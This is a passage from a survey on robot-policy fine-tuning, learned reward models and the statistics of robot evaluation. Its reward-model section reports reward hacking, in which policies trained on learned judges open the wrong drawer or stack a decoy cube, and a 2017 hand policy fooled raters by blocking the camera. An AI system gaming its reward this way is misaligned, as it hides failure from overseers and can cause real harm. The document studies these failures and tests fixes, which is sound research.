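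Imitation learning moves a policy further from its old behavior than reinforcement learning does. Suppose a policy usually grasps a cup by the rim or the body and almost never by the handle. If the person in the demonstrations always uses the handle, imitation has to shift nearly all the probability to a grasp the policy hardly ever used. Reinforcement learning can only compare actions the policy tries, so it will strengthen the rim or the body grasp, whichever works better.

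The restriction on the updates is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It leaves each original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while B and A together contain about 262,000 at a rank of 32, the value Hu and colleagues used. But the small number of trained weights doesn't fully explain the result, because forgetting stayed at 0.6 points with a rank of 512. Training all the weights changed some layers far more than others, and by one measure the total change was about nine times as large as with LoRA. Hu and colleagues suspect that these large changes overwrote earlier skills.

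Size and pretraining also affect how much fine-tuning damages other tasks. When a network with 12 million parameters was trained by the same reinforcement learning method, its success rate fell from 66.8% to 13.1% on the training tasks and to zero on the held-out ones. For a small change Δ to the weights, the loss on earlier tasks rises by about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where the matrix F measures how sensitive that loss is to changes in the weights. In a large model, most directions of change barely affect earlier tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average sensitivity along the direction of training was 0.02 for OpenVLA-OFT and 0.16 for the small network.

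### Why the findings differ

These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Yadav and colleagues, Liu, Kim and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues all found that policies forgot heavily when they learned by imitation from new data alone. Policies kept their skills when the training included old data, or when it combined reinforcement learning with restricted updates and a large pretrained model.

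The last row of the table shows that reinforcement learning alone isn't enough. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier model, VPT, whose training collapsed after some initial progress when its developers removed a penalty for moving away from the pretrained policy. Hu and colleagues used no such penalty, but LoRA limited the changes to their policy in another way.

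The studies also differ in what they count as earlier abilities. In the Spatial suite, every training and held-out task is to put a black bowl on a plate, and only the bowl's starting place differs. An improvement on the held-out tasks is therefore weak evidence that the policy can still open a drawer. Yadav and colleagues tested a broader sample, with 20 tasks from four suites in simulation and 17 different instructions on the physical robot. Hu and colleagues found little forgetting over a sequence of 30 tasks from three suites, but the policy had just been trained on those tasks. In *π_RL* (2025), reinforcement learning also preserved skills from the imitation phase, and its gains carried over to changes in appearance and execution but not to new kinds of task.

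Averaging weights is also less useful when fine-tuning has caused little forgetting. Hu and colleagues tested RETAIN with a = 0.5 in their reinforcement learning setup, where it reached 66.0% on the Spatial training tasks, compared with 81.2% without averaging. Averaging discarded half of each improvement and also lowered held-out success. RETAIN had worked after imitation on a few dozen demonstrations, where much of the change to the weights was harmful.

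### Abilities lost before the first robot task

Turning a vision-language model into a VLA is a form of fine-tuning. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that the vision-language model Qwen3-VL fell from 88.87% to 0.04% on POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions about which objects are in a picture, after training only on robot data. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model must have almost entirely stopped giving usable answers, though it may still have recognized the objects. Mixing in an equal amount of question-and-answer data did not prevent the decline.

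*Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) found that OpenVLA did worse than the vision-language model it came from in nearly every area of visual knowledge, with the largest losses on subjects such as traffic signs, arrows and weather symbols. OpenVLA kept its knowledge of colors, probably because robot instructions often mention them, which fits the account of the loss function above. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) proposes averaging weights here too, to restore language abilities without further training.

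### When specialization makes sense

Losing other abilities does no harm if the robot never needs them. A robot that only racks plates, for example, doesn't need to open drawers. If the robot does mixed work, whether the new policy is better overall depends on the break-even weight, as it did for the cup policy. Suppose fine-tuning raises success at racking plates from 30% to 75% and lowers success on everything else from 60% to 40%. The new policy is then better overall as long as other tasks make up less than 69% of the robot's work.

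A lab can often avoid this trade-off by keeping the original weights and loading the specialized ones only for their own task. Hu and colleagues tested a version of this with a separate LoRA add-on for each task. It scored 79.6% on the Spatial training tasks, close to the single policy's 81.2%, and forgetting was zero by design. The held-out tasks did not improve, because the policy used its original weights for them. This arrangement suits a workplace with a fixed list of jobs. It is harder to use in a home, where the robot would have to choose the right weights when someone asks for a task that is not on the list or that combines several.

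The owner of a specialist policy can ignore the lost drawer skill but not the drop from 70–80% to 30–50% in new settings, because even a specialist has to cope with new plates, racks and lighting. Yadav and colleagues note that earlier projects got robust policies by fine-tuning on tens or hundreds of hours of demonstrations. Most labs have fewer than 100 demonstrations or a few hours of data, so they will probably get a narrow specialist unless they also use old data or averaging.

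## Learned reward models that raise success and wrong-object failures together

Hu and colleagues could train their policy on the simulator's own success checker because a simulator records where every object is. A physical robot has only its cameras and joint readings. Even in simulation, someone has to write a checker for each task, and these checkers make mistakes. Many labs therefore use a reward model, a neural network that scores an attempt from images of it and the instruction. One network can score many tasks without new code. It can also score an attempt that is still under way, which gives the policy credit for partial progress.

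Wan and colleagues compare methods of evaluating robots on how cheaply, early and often each can be used, and on how informative a high score is about the task. High scores tend to be less informative when the method is cheaper and can be used earlier and more often. A person can judge most directly whether a robot did what people wanted, but paying someone to watch every training episode is rarely practical.

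In 2017, Christiano and colleagues tried to save human labor by training a reward model on people's judgments of which of two short clips showed better behavior, and training policies on the model's predictions. In one simulated task, a robot hand had to grasp an object. The policy learned to move the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding it. This fooled the people who compared the clips, and the reward model reproduced their mistake.

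Developers now usually build reward models on pretrained vision-language models. Two released in 2026 are Robometer, which estimates a robot's progress and its probability of success, and RoboReward-8B, which grades an attempt from 1 to 5. A lab can train a policy with reinforcement learning, using such a score as the reward.

### How often learned judges are right

Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026), in *FailBench*, asked 13 vision-language models whether the robot had succeeded in each of 2,197 recorded attempts. The recordings came from 14 public collections, 12 of them made with physical robots. The team reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly. Guessing, or always giving the same answer, scores 0.5.

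The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. It dates from 2025, so newer general models may do better. RoboReward-8B scored 0.62, while the general model it was fine-tuned from scored 0.68. All five models trained specifically to detect robot failures scored below their base models, though two of the differences were negligible.

Such weaknesses can be missed in published accuracy figures. RoboFAC-7B, one of the five, had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in that test were failures. On a balanced sample from the same collection, it labeled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

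The models did well when they could judge the outcome from which object had moved, but badly when it depended on whether two things were touching. On recordings of precise assembly work, none scored above 0.60, partly because the decisive contact may occupy only a few dozen pixels. Cropping the images to the relevant area raised Gemini's average by 2.3 points.

Navasardyan and colleagues also read the written reasoning of Gemma-4-31B, the second-best model. The reasoning often described the evidence as unclear, but the final answer was still "success". In one recording, an apple fell on the way to a bowl, but the model's reasoning described it as clearly visible inside the bowl. The team followed no fixed protocol and read only a small share of the errors, so these examples are weak evidence of a general bias toward success. RoboFAC-7B was biased toward answering "failure".

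Like errors in hand-written checkers, these errors can do more damage in training than in evaluation. When Wan and colleagues finished their literature search in July 2026, they knew of no controlled measurement of how far a robot policy can be optimized against a learned judge before the score stops reflecting how well the policy does the task.

### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on learned rewards and determined what the robot had done from the simulator's record of object positions, which the reward models had no access to. In their main task, the robot faces a cabinet and receives the instruction "open the middle drawer". An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends up at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot opens the upper drawer, which starts partly open, by more than another 20 mm.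 All remaining failures are classed as "other".

The starting policy had learned from demonstrations alone. On 512 fixed test episodes, it succeeded 17.2% of the time and had 14.1% wrong-object failures. Each training run then gave it 5,040 further attempts. The main reward was Robometer's estimate of the probability of success, based on eight frames of each attempt. For comparison, the team ran the same training with a reward for true completion, meaning how far the middle drawer had really opened. The table shows the changes in percentage points:

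| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Success and wrong-object failure rates both rose in all five Robometer runs. Wrong-object failures rose 9.2 points more than with the true-completion reward (95% interval about 5 to 13 points). Three more runs with each reward gave a similar result, with a difference of 8.3 points over all eight pairs. The training was otherwise the same, so the difference must come from the reward.

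The recipe in the second row, from Robometer's developers, rewards estimated progress at every step and ends the episode once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, this probability exceeded 0.6 in 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. Robometer's developers had reported that RoboReward gives high scores to robots that handle the wrong object and that training reinforces the mistake, and Luo and colleagues found the same fault in Robometer.

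They repeated the experiment with another starting policy and cabinet position. Robometer training raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8, whereas a true-completion reward raised success by 13.3 points and left wrong-object failures about the same. This is a less clean test than the main one because the starting policy had already trained on both reward models. They also compared the same test episodes before and after training. Over five runs, 302 failures of other kinds became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

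Luo and colleagues then tested policies from the main experiment on a physical arm, with a cabinet built to match the simulated one and no further training. Each row below covers 120 trials, and the trained policies come from three runs per reward:

| Policy | Success (%) | Wrong-object failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0 | 10.0 |

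The Robometer policies had a wrong-object failure rate 14.2 points higher than the true-completion policies (95% interval about 4 to 25 points). The Robometer reward fairly clearly led to more of these failures, but how many more is uncertain. Each Robometer policy opened the wrong drawer in 9 to 11 of its 40 trials, and each true-completion policy did so in 3 to 5. The difference in success between the two rewards could easily be due to chance.

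A success rate counts opening the wrong drawer and never touching the cabinet as the same failure. Whether Robometer training made the robot more useful depends on how much harm opening the wrong drawer does. Suppose a success is worth 1, a wrong-object failure is worth −c, and any other failure is worth 0. In the simulator, training changed the average value of 100 attempts by 10.2 − 10.9c, so the robot became less useful if c is above about 0.94. On the physical robot, success rose by 6.7 points and wrong-object failures by 15.8, so the threshold for c falls to about 0.42. Opening the wrong drawer is mostly a nuisance, but the harm from handing someone the wrong medicine could far exceed the value of a success.

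### Why both outcomes become more common

Training on a learned reward often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, π₀. Wang and colleagues give the same objective for training language models on human feedback. The new policy π should maximize

E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's behavior has moved from the original, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. A small β allows strong optimization.

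Let τ stand for one complete attempt, with probability π(τ) and reward r(τ). Written out, the objective is

Σ π(τ) r(τ) − β Σ π(τ) log(π(τ) / π₀(τ))

The probabilities must add up to 1. Adding a multiplier λ for that condition and setting the derivative with respect to π(τ) to zero gives

r(τ) − β log(π(τ) / π₀(τ)) − β − λ = 0

and therefore

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) · e^(r(τ)/β)

The best policy under this objective multiplies the original probability of every attempt by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If all attempts with outcome c receive the same reward r_c, the outcome's new share is

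p(c) = p₀(c) e^(r_c/β) / Σ p₀(k) e^(r_k/β)

where the sum runs over all outcomes k. Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to 1/β, the strength of optimization, gives r_c minus the current average reward. An outcome therefore becomes more common as long as it scores above average, even if another outcome scores higher still. When rewards vary within an outcome, the same rule holds for weak optimization, with the outcome's mean reward in place of r_c.

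Robometer gave the starting policy's successes an average of 0.64 and its wrong-object failures 0.61. The average over all attempts was 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for other failures. As an illustration, not a result from Luo and colleagues, suppose that every attempt receives exactly the average for its outcome and that β is 0.5:

| Outcome | Starting share (%) | Reward | e^(r/β) | New share (%) |
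|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2 | 0.64 | 3.60 | 29.7 |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1 | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23.0 |
| Other failure | 68.7 | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47.3 |

Success rises to about 30% and wrong-object failures to about 23%, while other failures become less common. With stronger optimization, wrong-object failures keep increasing until the average reward passes 0.61, which happens near β = 0.11 in this example. At that point, they make up 37% of attempts and successes make up 59%. Successes start to replace wrong-object failures only after that.

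The formula approximates the actual training, which can also produce behavior the starting policy never showed. Luo and colleagues reweighted the 512 recorded attempts until the average reward had risen as much as it did in training. This predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures. Over eight runs, success rose by 10.0 points and wrong-object failures by 10.2, so the formula got the direction of both changes right but underestimated the increase in wrong-object failures.

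### When success falls too

With the second starting policy, Robometer gave wrong-object failures a higher average score (0.70) than successes (0.63). The same formula then predicts that success will first rise and then fall as β decreases. As an illustration, if other failures score 0.13 and rewards are again constant within each outcome, success climbs from 23% to about 45% near β = 0.17. It then drops to 25% at β = 0.05 and to 4% at β = 0.02, where nearly every attempt opens the wrong drawer.

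Luo and colleagues observed such a fall in a more restricted kind of training. Their diffusion policies turn random noise into motions step by step. For these tests, they left the policy unchanged and trained only a selector that picked one of 24 fixed noise sequences. In two runs with GRPO, a method that compares attempts within a group, successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4 out of 64 attempts. Wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53, and the average Robometer score more than doubled.

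A lab that monitors true success would catch this decline but miss the earlier stage, in which success and wrong-object failures rise together. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking narrowly, requiring the true objective to get worse, so the earlier stage counts under their definition only if that objective penalizes opening the wrong drawer.

The effect also depends on the reward and the task. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the 20 runs that trained a selector on a learned reward, but in none of the six drawer runs that used LIV, an older model that measures how well an image matches a text.

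### An accurate average with a blind spot

Before using a reward model, a lab would normally check whether it gives successes higher scores than failures. A common measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Robometer's AUROC on the first starting policy's attempts was 0.850, which looks good, but it was only 0.539 when successes were compared with wrong-object failures alone.

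The overall figure is a weighted average of the AUROC for each kind of failure. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures, or 17%:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.85

Most of the other failures barely move the drawer, so they are easy to tell from successes, and they dominate the average. If only 5% of the failures had involved the wrong drawer, the reward model would have looked more accurate, with an overall AUROC of about 0.90, because fewer of the failures would have been hard to tell from successes.

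The team tested whether Robometer's score depends on which drawer the instruction names by rescoring recorded attempts with different instructions. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that had opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. With "pick up the cup", the average was below 0.02 for every outcome. The score therefore depends heavily on the kind of action and hardly at all on which drawer the instruction names.

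This seems to conflict with Navasardyan and colleagues, whose reading of errors suggested that vision-language models mostly detect when a robot handles the wrong object. But they looked mainly at Gemma-4-31B, a much larger general model, and their examples include objects of the wrong color, whereas the drawers differ mainly in position. On one FailBench collection, where half of the failures involve the wrong object and half a wrong placement or state, RoboReward-8B scored 0.52, close to chance, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.79. A general model might therefore be a better reward for the drawer task, but Luo and colleagues did not train a policy on one.

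Wan and colleagues suggest scoring the policy before and after training with a panel of judges not used in training. Dividing the gain on the panel by the gain on the training reward would show how much of the improvement is real. On the drawer task, the panel could easily share the training reward's fault. RoboReward-8B gives successes and wrong-object failures the same average score, 0.95, so it would score a newly opened upper drawer as an improvement too. Combining general models may not help much either. In FailBench, a majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78, while the best single model in the same comparison scored 0.76.

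### A check before training

The reweighting rule needs only the starting policy's attempts, so a lab can apply it before training. Luo and colleagues collect one set of attempts from the starting policy, label each outcome and score each attempt with the proposed reward. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, this check predicts that training will make those failures more common. The check took 120 to 512 attempts in these experiments, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Without a simulator to supply the labels, a person can label the attempts from video.

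The difficult part is deciding which attempts a wrong-object failure could replace. On the drawer task, Luo and colleagues compared wrong-object failures with all attempts. In their second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so swapping the two cubes largely swapped which one it stacked. A stacked decoy therefore took the place of a correct stack, and the team compared those two outcomes.

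With a decoy of nearly the same red, the results were:

| Position of the correct cube | Mean score, decoy stacked | Mean score, correct cube stacked | Decoy stacks before training (%) | Decoy stacks after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.67 | 0.55 | 20 | 69 |
| Second | 0.52 | 0.73 | 18 | 0 |

Robometer scored stacks higher when the robot took the cube from the second position, whichever cube was there. Training on it therefore taught the robot to stack the decoy in one arrangement and the correct cube in the other. Success reached 88% when the correct cube was in the second position. A lab that tested only that arrangement would have concluded that the reward worked well.

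The choice of comparison determined whether the prediction was right. With the correct cube in the second position, the average score across all attempts was 0.34. A stacked decoy scored 0.52, above that average, so the rule from the drawer task would have predicted more decoy stacks, but they disappeared. Applying the check to a new task requires knowing which of the policy's behaviors increase at the expense of others. On the stacking task, the team learned this by swapping the cubes.

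In a third arrangement, the correct cube was in the first position and training included both near-red and blue decoys. The starting policy chose a position in much the same way with either decoy color, so the team pooled Robometer's preferences across the two colors and predicted no increase in decoy stacks. The trained policies never stacked a decoy.

The check's predictions held in all nine studies where training could change the whole policy. The team made seven of the nine predictions before training. These results are good evidence for the mechanism, but weaker than nine independent tests would be, because the studies cover only two tasks and three starting policies, and eight of them use some form of Robometer.

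### Putting the other objects back

Weaker optimization does not solve the problem. Under Robometer, wrong-object failures were already rising at the first checkpoint the team evaluated, and they rose further at every later one. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction made the ranking worse. On the rescored attempts, the original score ranked successes slightly above wrong-object failures, but the difference ranked successes far below them.

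The fix that worked removes the part of the score that comes from moving the wrong object. After each attempt, the simulator restores the recorded scene, returns every object the instruction does not name to its starting position, and renders the eight frames again. Robometer then scores the new images. If the robot was told to open the middle drawer but opened only the upper one, the new images show both drawers in their starting positions.

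On the first starting policy's attempts, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes stayed at 0.61. Because 0.19 was below the average of 0.27 over all attempts, the check predicted that wrong-object failures would not increase. Three training runs on the re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same as training on true completion. On the stacking arrangement where training on Robometer had led the robot to pick the decoy, success rose from 19% to 82% and the robot stopped stacking the decoy. In 120 trials on the physical arm, the drawer policies trained this way succeeded in 18.3% and opened the wrong drawer in 10.8%.

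Luo and colleagues also re-rendered the frames without resetting the objects. Wrong-object failures still increased, so the benefit came from the resetting. A simpler rule set the reward to zero if any unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. The arm nudged another drawer in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, so nearly all of them earned no reward under this rule. After training on it, the robot succeeded in 25 of 512 episodes, down from 88.

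The re-rendered reward misses damage to other objects. If the robot knocks over a glass on its way to the drawer, the simulator stands the glass up again before Robometer scores the scene. A lab that cares about such damage has to measure it separately. The method also needs a record of every object's position, so a lab can use it to train in a simulator but not on a physical robot that has only cameras.

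Another remedy uses labeled outcomes. The team trained a small classifier on 384 drawer attempts that the simulator had marked as successes or failures, then used its estimate as the reward for the second starting policy. Over six runs, success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-object failures did not increase. A lab without a simulator could label attempts by hand, but it would have to do so for each task, and the classifier could also misjudge some kinds of attempts. Some of the 384 attempts came from policies that had already trained on a learned reward, so the training data probably included many examples of the mistake the classifier had to prevent.

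All of these results come from simple tasks with one to eight training runs per reward, and the drawer policies still failed most of the time after training. A policy that rarely fails would have fewer low-scoring attempts that training could turn into wrong-object failures, so those failures might grow less or even shrink. With the scores from the example, a policy that already opens the right drawer 90% of the time would have an average reward of about 0.6, so a wrong-object failure scored at 0.61 would have almost no advantage.

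## Small samples, checkpoint choice and claimed improvements

A reported score can also rise while the policy, the checker and the test conditions stay the same. A success rate from a few dozen trials depends partly on luck. The lab also decides which trials to count, which version of its policy to report and when to stop testing. Most of these decisions look like ordinary lab work, but each can make a lucky result look like an improvement.

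### Eighteen successes in twenty trials

Suppose a cup policy succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, or 90%. If the trials are independent and the true success rate is p, the standard error over n trials is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.9 and n = 20, this is 6.7 points. The usual shortcut for a 95% confidence interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which gives an impossible upper limit of 103%. The Wilson interval, which Jiang and colleagues use for success rates, avoids this. With z = 1.96, its limits are

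(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 18 in 20, it runs from 70% to 97%.

Last year's policy succeeded in 16 of 20 trials. By Fisher's exact test, if the two policies were equally good, chance would divide the 34 successes at least this unevenly 66% of the time. Only a 17–17 split is more even, and it would occur the other 34% of the time. A 95% interval for the difference between the true success rates runs from −13 to +33 percentage points. The lab would need about 200 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 80% and 90%. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reports that physical tests typically have 10 to 60 trials.

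### The best of ten checkpoints

A training run produces a series of checkpoints, and the lab has to pick one. As in the earlier example of regressional Goodhart, suppose it has ten, each with a true success rate of 80%, and tests each in 50 trials. The standard error of each score is 5.7 percentage points. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the best score should be about 80 + 1.54 × 5.7 = 88.7%. The exact binomial calculation gives 88.3%. In 39% of cases, the best score is at least 90%. If all checkpoints are tested on the same starting arrangements, their errors are partly correlated, and the best score overstates the true rate by less.

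The lab chose the winning checkpoint because its 50 trials went unusually well. A fresh set of trials had no part in that choice, so its expected result is the checkpoint's true rate, 80%. The fresh score still has a standard error of 5.7 points, and the lab has to report it whatever it is. If the lab retests several checkpoints and again reports the best score, the bias comes back.

*Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (2026) describes such a retest for a compressed VLA. The chosen checkpoint had succeeded in 24 of 36 trials on the selection set, five more than the uncompressed original. On new layouts it succeeded in 18 of 36, one more than the original. Two neighboring checkpoints succeeded in 20 and 21 of those trials, but the team had fixed its choice beforehand and reported 18. Luck may not explain the whole drop, because the selection set repeated layouts from the training recordings.

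A lab can also decide in advance which checkpoints will count. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks for humanoid robots, reports the average of the last five. Reporting each run's best checkpoint would have raised the scores by an average of 5.5 points for one method and 13.6 for another. With about 20 checkpoints and 100 episodes each, luck can add at most about 9 points, so part of the 13.6-point gain must be real. On one task, closing a dishwasher, the second method peaked at 97.0% on average and ended at 27.2%. Choosing an earlier checkpoint is sensible here, and the lab could get proper credit for it by running a fresh test.

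Some papers disclose that they chose checkpoints using their test episodes. *WireCraft* (2026), a benchmark for plugging in cables, describes its figures as optimistic for this reason. The original scores in *SOAR* (2026) had the same weakness, so the team also tested the final checkpoints of its policy and a rival policy on separate episodes. SOAR's average remained higher in all five groups of tasks. Choosing checkpoints the same way for both policies inflates both scores, but the policies may well still rank in the same order.

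Selecting checkpoints without test trials would avoid the problem, but validation loss, the obvious substitute, works badly. It measures how poorly a policy predicts the actions in demonstrations kept out of training. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026), a study of a chess-playing robot, the model with the best validation loss never succeeded. *The Latent That Never Was* (2026) re-ran an earlier experiment on whether an extra encoder helps a policy. The version with the encoder led by 4.4 points at the final checkpoints but trailed by 4.1 points at checkpoints chosen by validation loss from the same training runs. *RACE* (2026) proposes a different score, also calculated from a policy's predictions on recorded successes, meant to track real success more closely.

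### Which records the published averages can prove

Researchers usually claim progress by showing that a new policy beats the previous best average on a benchmark. Jiang and colleagues asked how many of these leads are statistically significant, meaning that a lead that large would be unlikely if the new policy were no better.

Their test compares the policies episode by episode, on the same starting arrangements. For task t, let dₜ be the number of episodes that only the new policy completed minus the number that only the old one completed. Let sₜ be the number of episodes on which the two disagree, and S the number of episodes per task. The test statistic is

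Z = Σdₜ / √( S/(S − 1) · Σ(sₜ − dₜ²/S) )

The improvement is significant at the 5% level if Z exceeds 1.645. Episodes where both policies succeed or both fail add nothing to either sum.

Published averages fix the numerator but leave the disagreements unknown. Suppose a LIBERO suite has ten tasks with 50 episodes each, the old policy scores 97% and the new one 98%. The new policy therefore has five more successes in 500 episodes. Two very different sets of results fit these averages:

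| Results, spread evenly over the tasks | Only new succeeds | Only old succeeds | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new policy fixes five failures and adds none | 5 | 0 | 2.24 |
| The policies fail on entirely different episodes | 15 | 10 | 0.99 |

The lead is significant in just one of the two cases, and a reader who sees only 97% and 98% can't tell which case applies.

Jiang and colleagues therefore calculate two cutoffs from the averages. A lead below the lower cutoff is never significant, and a lead at or above the upper one always is. In this example, the cutoffs are three and eight successes (eight is 1.6 points), so a lead of three to seven may or may not be significant, depending on the results of individual trials. If the old policy succeeds 50% of the time, the upper cutoff rises to 36 successes, or 7.2 points, because the two policies can differ on more trials.

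They applied the cutoffs to published claims, comparing each policy with the previous best named in its own paper:

| Benchmark | Claims provably significant (%) |
|---|---|
| LIBERO | 19.8 |
| SimplerEnv | 19.7 |
| RoboCasa | 53.3 |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 73.7 |

RoboCasa and RoboTwin have fewer published results, so their scores are further apart, and larger leads are easier to prove. The higher shares don't show that labs test more carefully on these benchmarks.

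The other 80% of LIBERO claims may still be true. Some might pass if the labs released the results of individual episodes, which Jiang and colleagues ask benchmarks to require. A policy can also be half a point better even if 500 episodes are too few to show it.

A provably significant lead also does not establish that a method is better. The significance test assumes that the lab chose its policy without looking at the benchmark results, but LIBERO has no separate validation set for making that choice. For the small probe without language input, choosing the best checkpoint instead of the last one raised the suite scores by 0.6 to 4.4 points. In the example above, a lead of 1.6 points was enough for "provable" significance.

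Repeating a simulated test can also change the score. Jiang and colleagues ran the same LIBERO policy from the same starting states on two computers with different main processors. The simulated states diverged in all ten tasks, and in five the differences reached the camera images and the robot's actions. Some episodes ended differently. If a lab reruns its test and keeps the higher score, it is again selecting for luck.

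### Decisions beside the robot

In a physical test, a person sets up the scene. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that people who record demonstrations learn how to arrange a scene so that the robot does well. They recommend that someone else run the tests and match each starting arrangement to a reference, using marks on the table or an overlaid camera image. If every policy faces the same arrangements, the lab can also compare the results pair by pair.

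The evaluator may also have to decide whether a trial counts. Suppose a policy succeeds 80% of the time. If the evaluator discards half of its failures because the cup seemed badly placed, and replaces them with new trials, the score rises to 89%. If every failure gets a second attempt and only the second attempt counts, the score rises to 96%. A lab can limit this inflation by writing down beforehand what voids a trial, such as a power failure, and reporting how many trials it voided.

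Stopping rules matter for the same reason. A lab that stops when its policy is ahead will tend to stop on a lucky streak. Suppose it compares two equally good policies in five equal batches and checks for significance at the 5% level after each batch. It will find a "significant" difference about 14% of the time. Fixing the number of trials in advance prevents this, provided the lab completes them. On RoboArena, where volunteers run the comparisons, some teams often left assigned evaluations unfinished, according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*

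Uneven tuning is harder to correct. If a lab tests ten settings of its own policy and one of the baseline for 50 trials each, and every version truly succeeds 80% of the time, the lab's best-scoring setting will lead the baseline by about 8 points on average. A fresh test removes that lead. But tuning can also improve a policy, and a fresh test will then confirm the lead even if the same effort would have improved the baseline just as much. The score is correct, but it doesn't show that the lab's method is better. The lab can address this only by tuning both policies equally, or at least by reporting how many settings it tried for each.

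Knowing which policy is running can influence how an evaluator places the cup and judges a doubtful episode. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend alternating between policies within one session, with the evaluator unaware of which one is running. Randomizing the order makes the policy harder to guess and spreads the effects of changes in the lab across all policies. Their shirt-folding policy's failures after the lab was reorganized are unlikely to be due to chance (about 1 in 500). If they had tested one policy before the reorganization and another after it, the effect of the reorganization would have looked like a difference between the policies.

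They also advise that the designer of the behavior write the success criteria and that someone else apply them. An evaluator who didn't write the criteria is more likely to notice where they are ambiguous.

### Tests that can stop early

When a lab compares two policies, a fixed number of trials wastes effort if one is clearly better and may be too small if they are close. Sequential tests let the lab check the results after every pair of trials without raising the risk of a false claim.

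Snyder, Hancock and colleagues designed a sequential test called STEP for success-or-failure results. The lab chooses an acceptable risk of a false claim, say 5%, and a maximum number of trials, say 50 per policy. STEP spreads the risk evenly, so each pair of trials, one per policy, adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk allowed so far. Before testing begins, STEP calculates which pairs of success counts justify stopping at each stage without exceeding that limit. The lab then only has to look up its current counts.

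The team applied STEP to recorded trials to see when it would have stopped:

| Comparison | Success rates (%) | Trials run per policy or condition | STEP stops after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, early and late checkpoint | 56 and 92 | 50 | 19 |
| Cleaning a spill, changed and familiar objects | 28 and 80 | 50 | 8 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, Octo and OpenVLA | 68 and 76 | 100 | Undecided |

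The sequential test would have saved 31 trials per policy on the towel task and 42 per condition on the spill task. For three simulated tasks with 1,500 trials per policy in total, it needed 392, while two earlier sequential tests needed 554 and 578. Ordinary trial numbers may be too small for the carrot comparison between two open-source VLAs. If their true success rates are 68% and 76%, the lab would have to allow for up to 500 trials per policy to tell them apart confidently.

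Another way to save trials is to record more than success or failure. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, introduce N-SCORE, which accepts any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of subtasks completed. It keeps a running measure of evidence, X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials, with scores r₁ for the new policy and r₀ for the old one,

X_new = X · (1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀))

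where ξ, between 0 and 1, controls how strongly one pair counts. The test declares the new policy better once X reaches 1/α, or 20 for a 5% risk. With ξ = 0.5, a trial that only the new policy completes multiplies X by 1.5, so eight of these in a row are enough. If the new policy is no better, X doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The lab can therefore look as often as it likes.

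They replayed comparisons between a pretrained policy and one trained from scratch, and counted the trials of both policies together:

| Tasks | Fixed number | STEP, success only | N-SCORE, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five simulated | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 |
| Five physical | 500 | 376 | 286 |

Partial credit saved 1,402 simulated trials (70%) and 214 physical ones (43%), though the percentages depend on the original numbers of trials, which were somewhat arbitrary. The two tests also measure different things. N-SCORE with partial credit finds the policy that makes more progress on average, which may not be the one that finishes more often, as the scoring of the whiteboard task showed.

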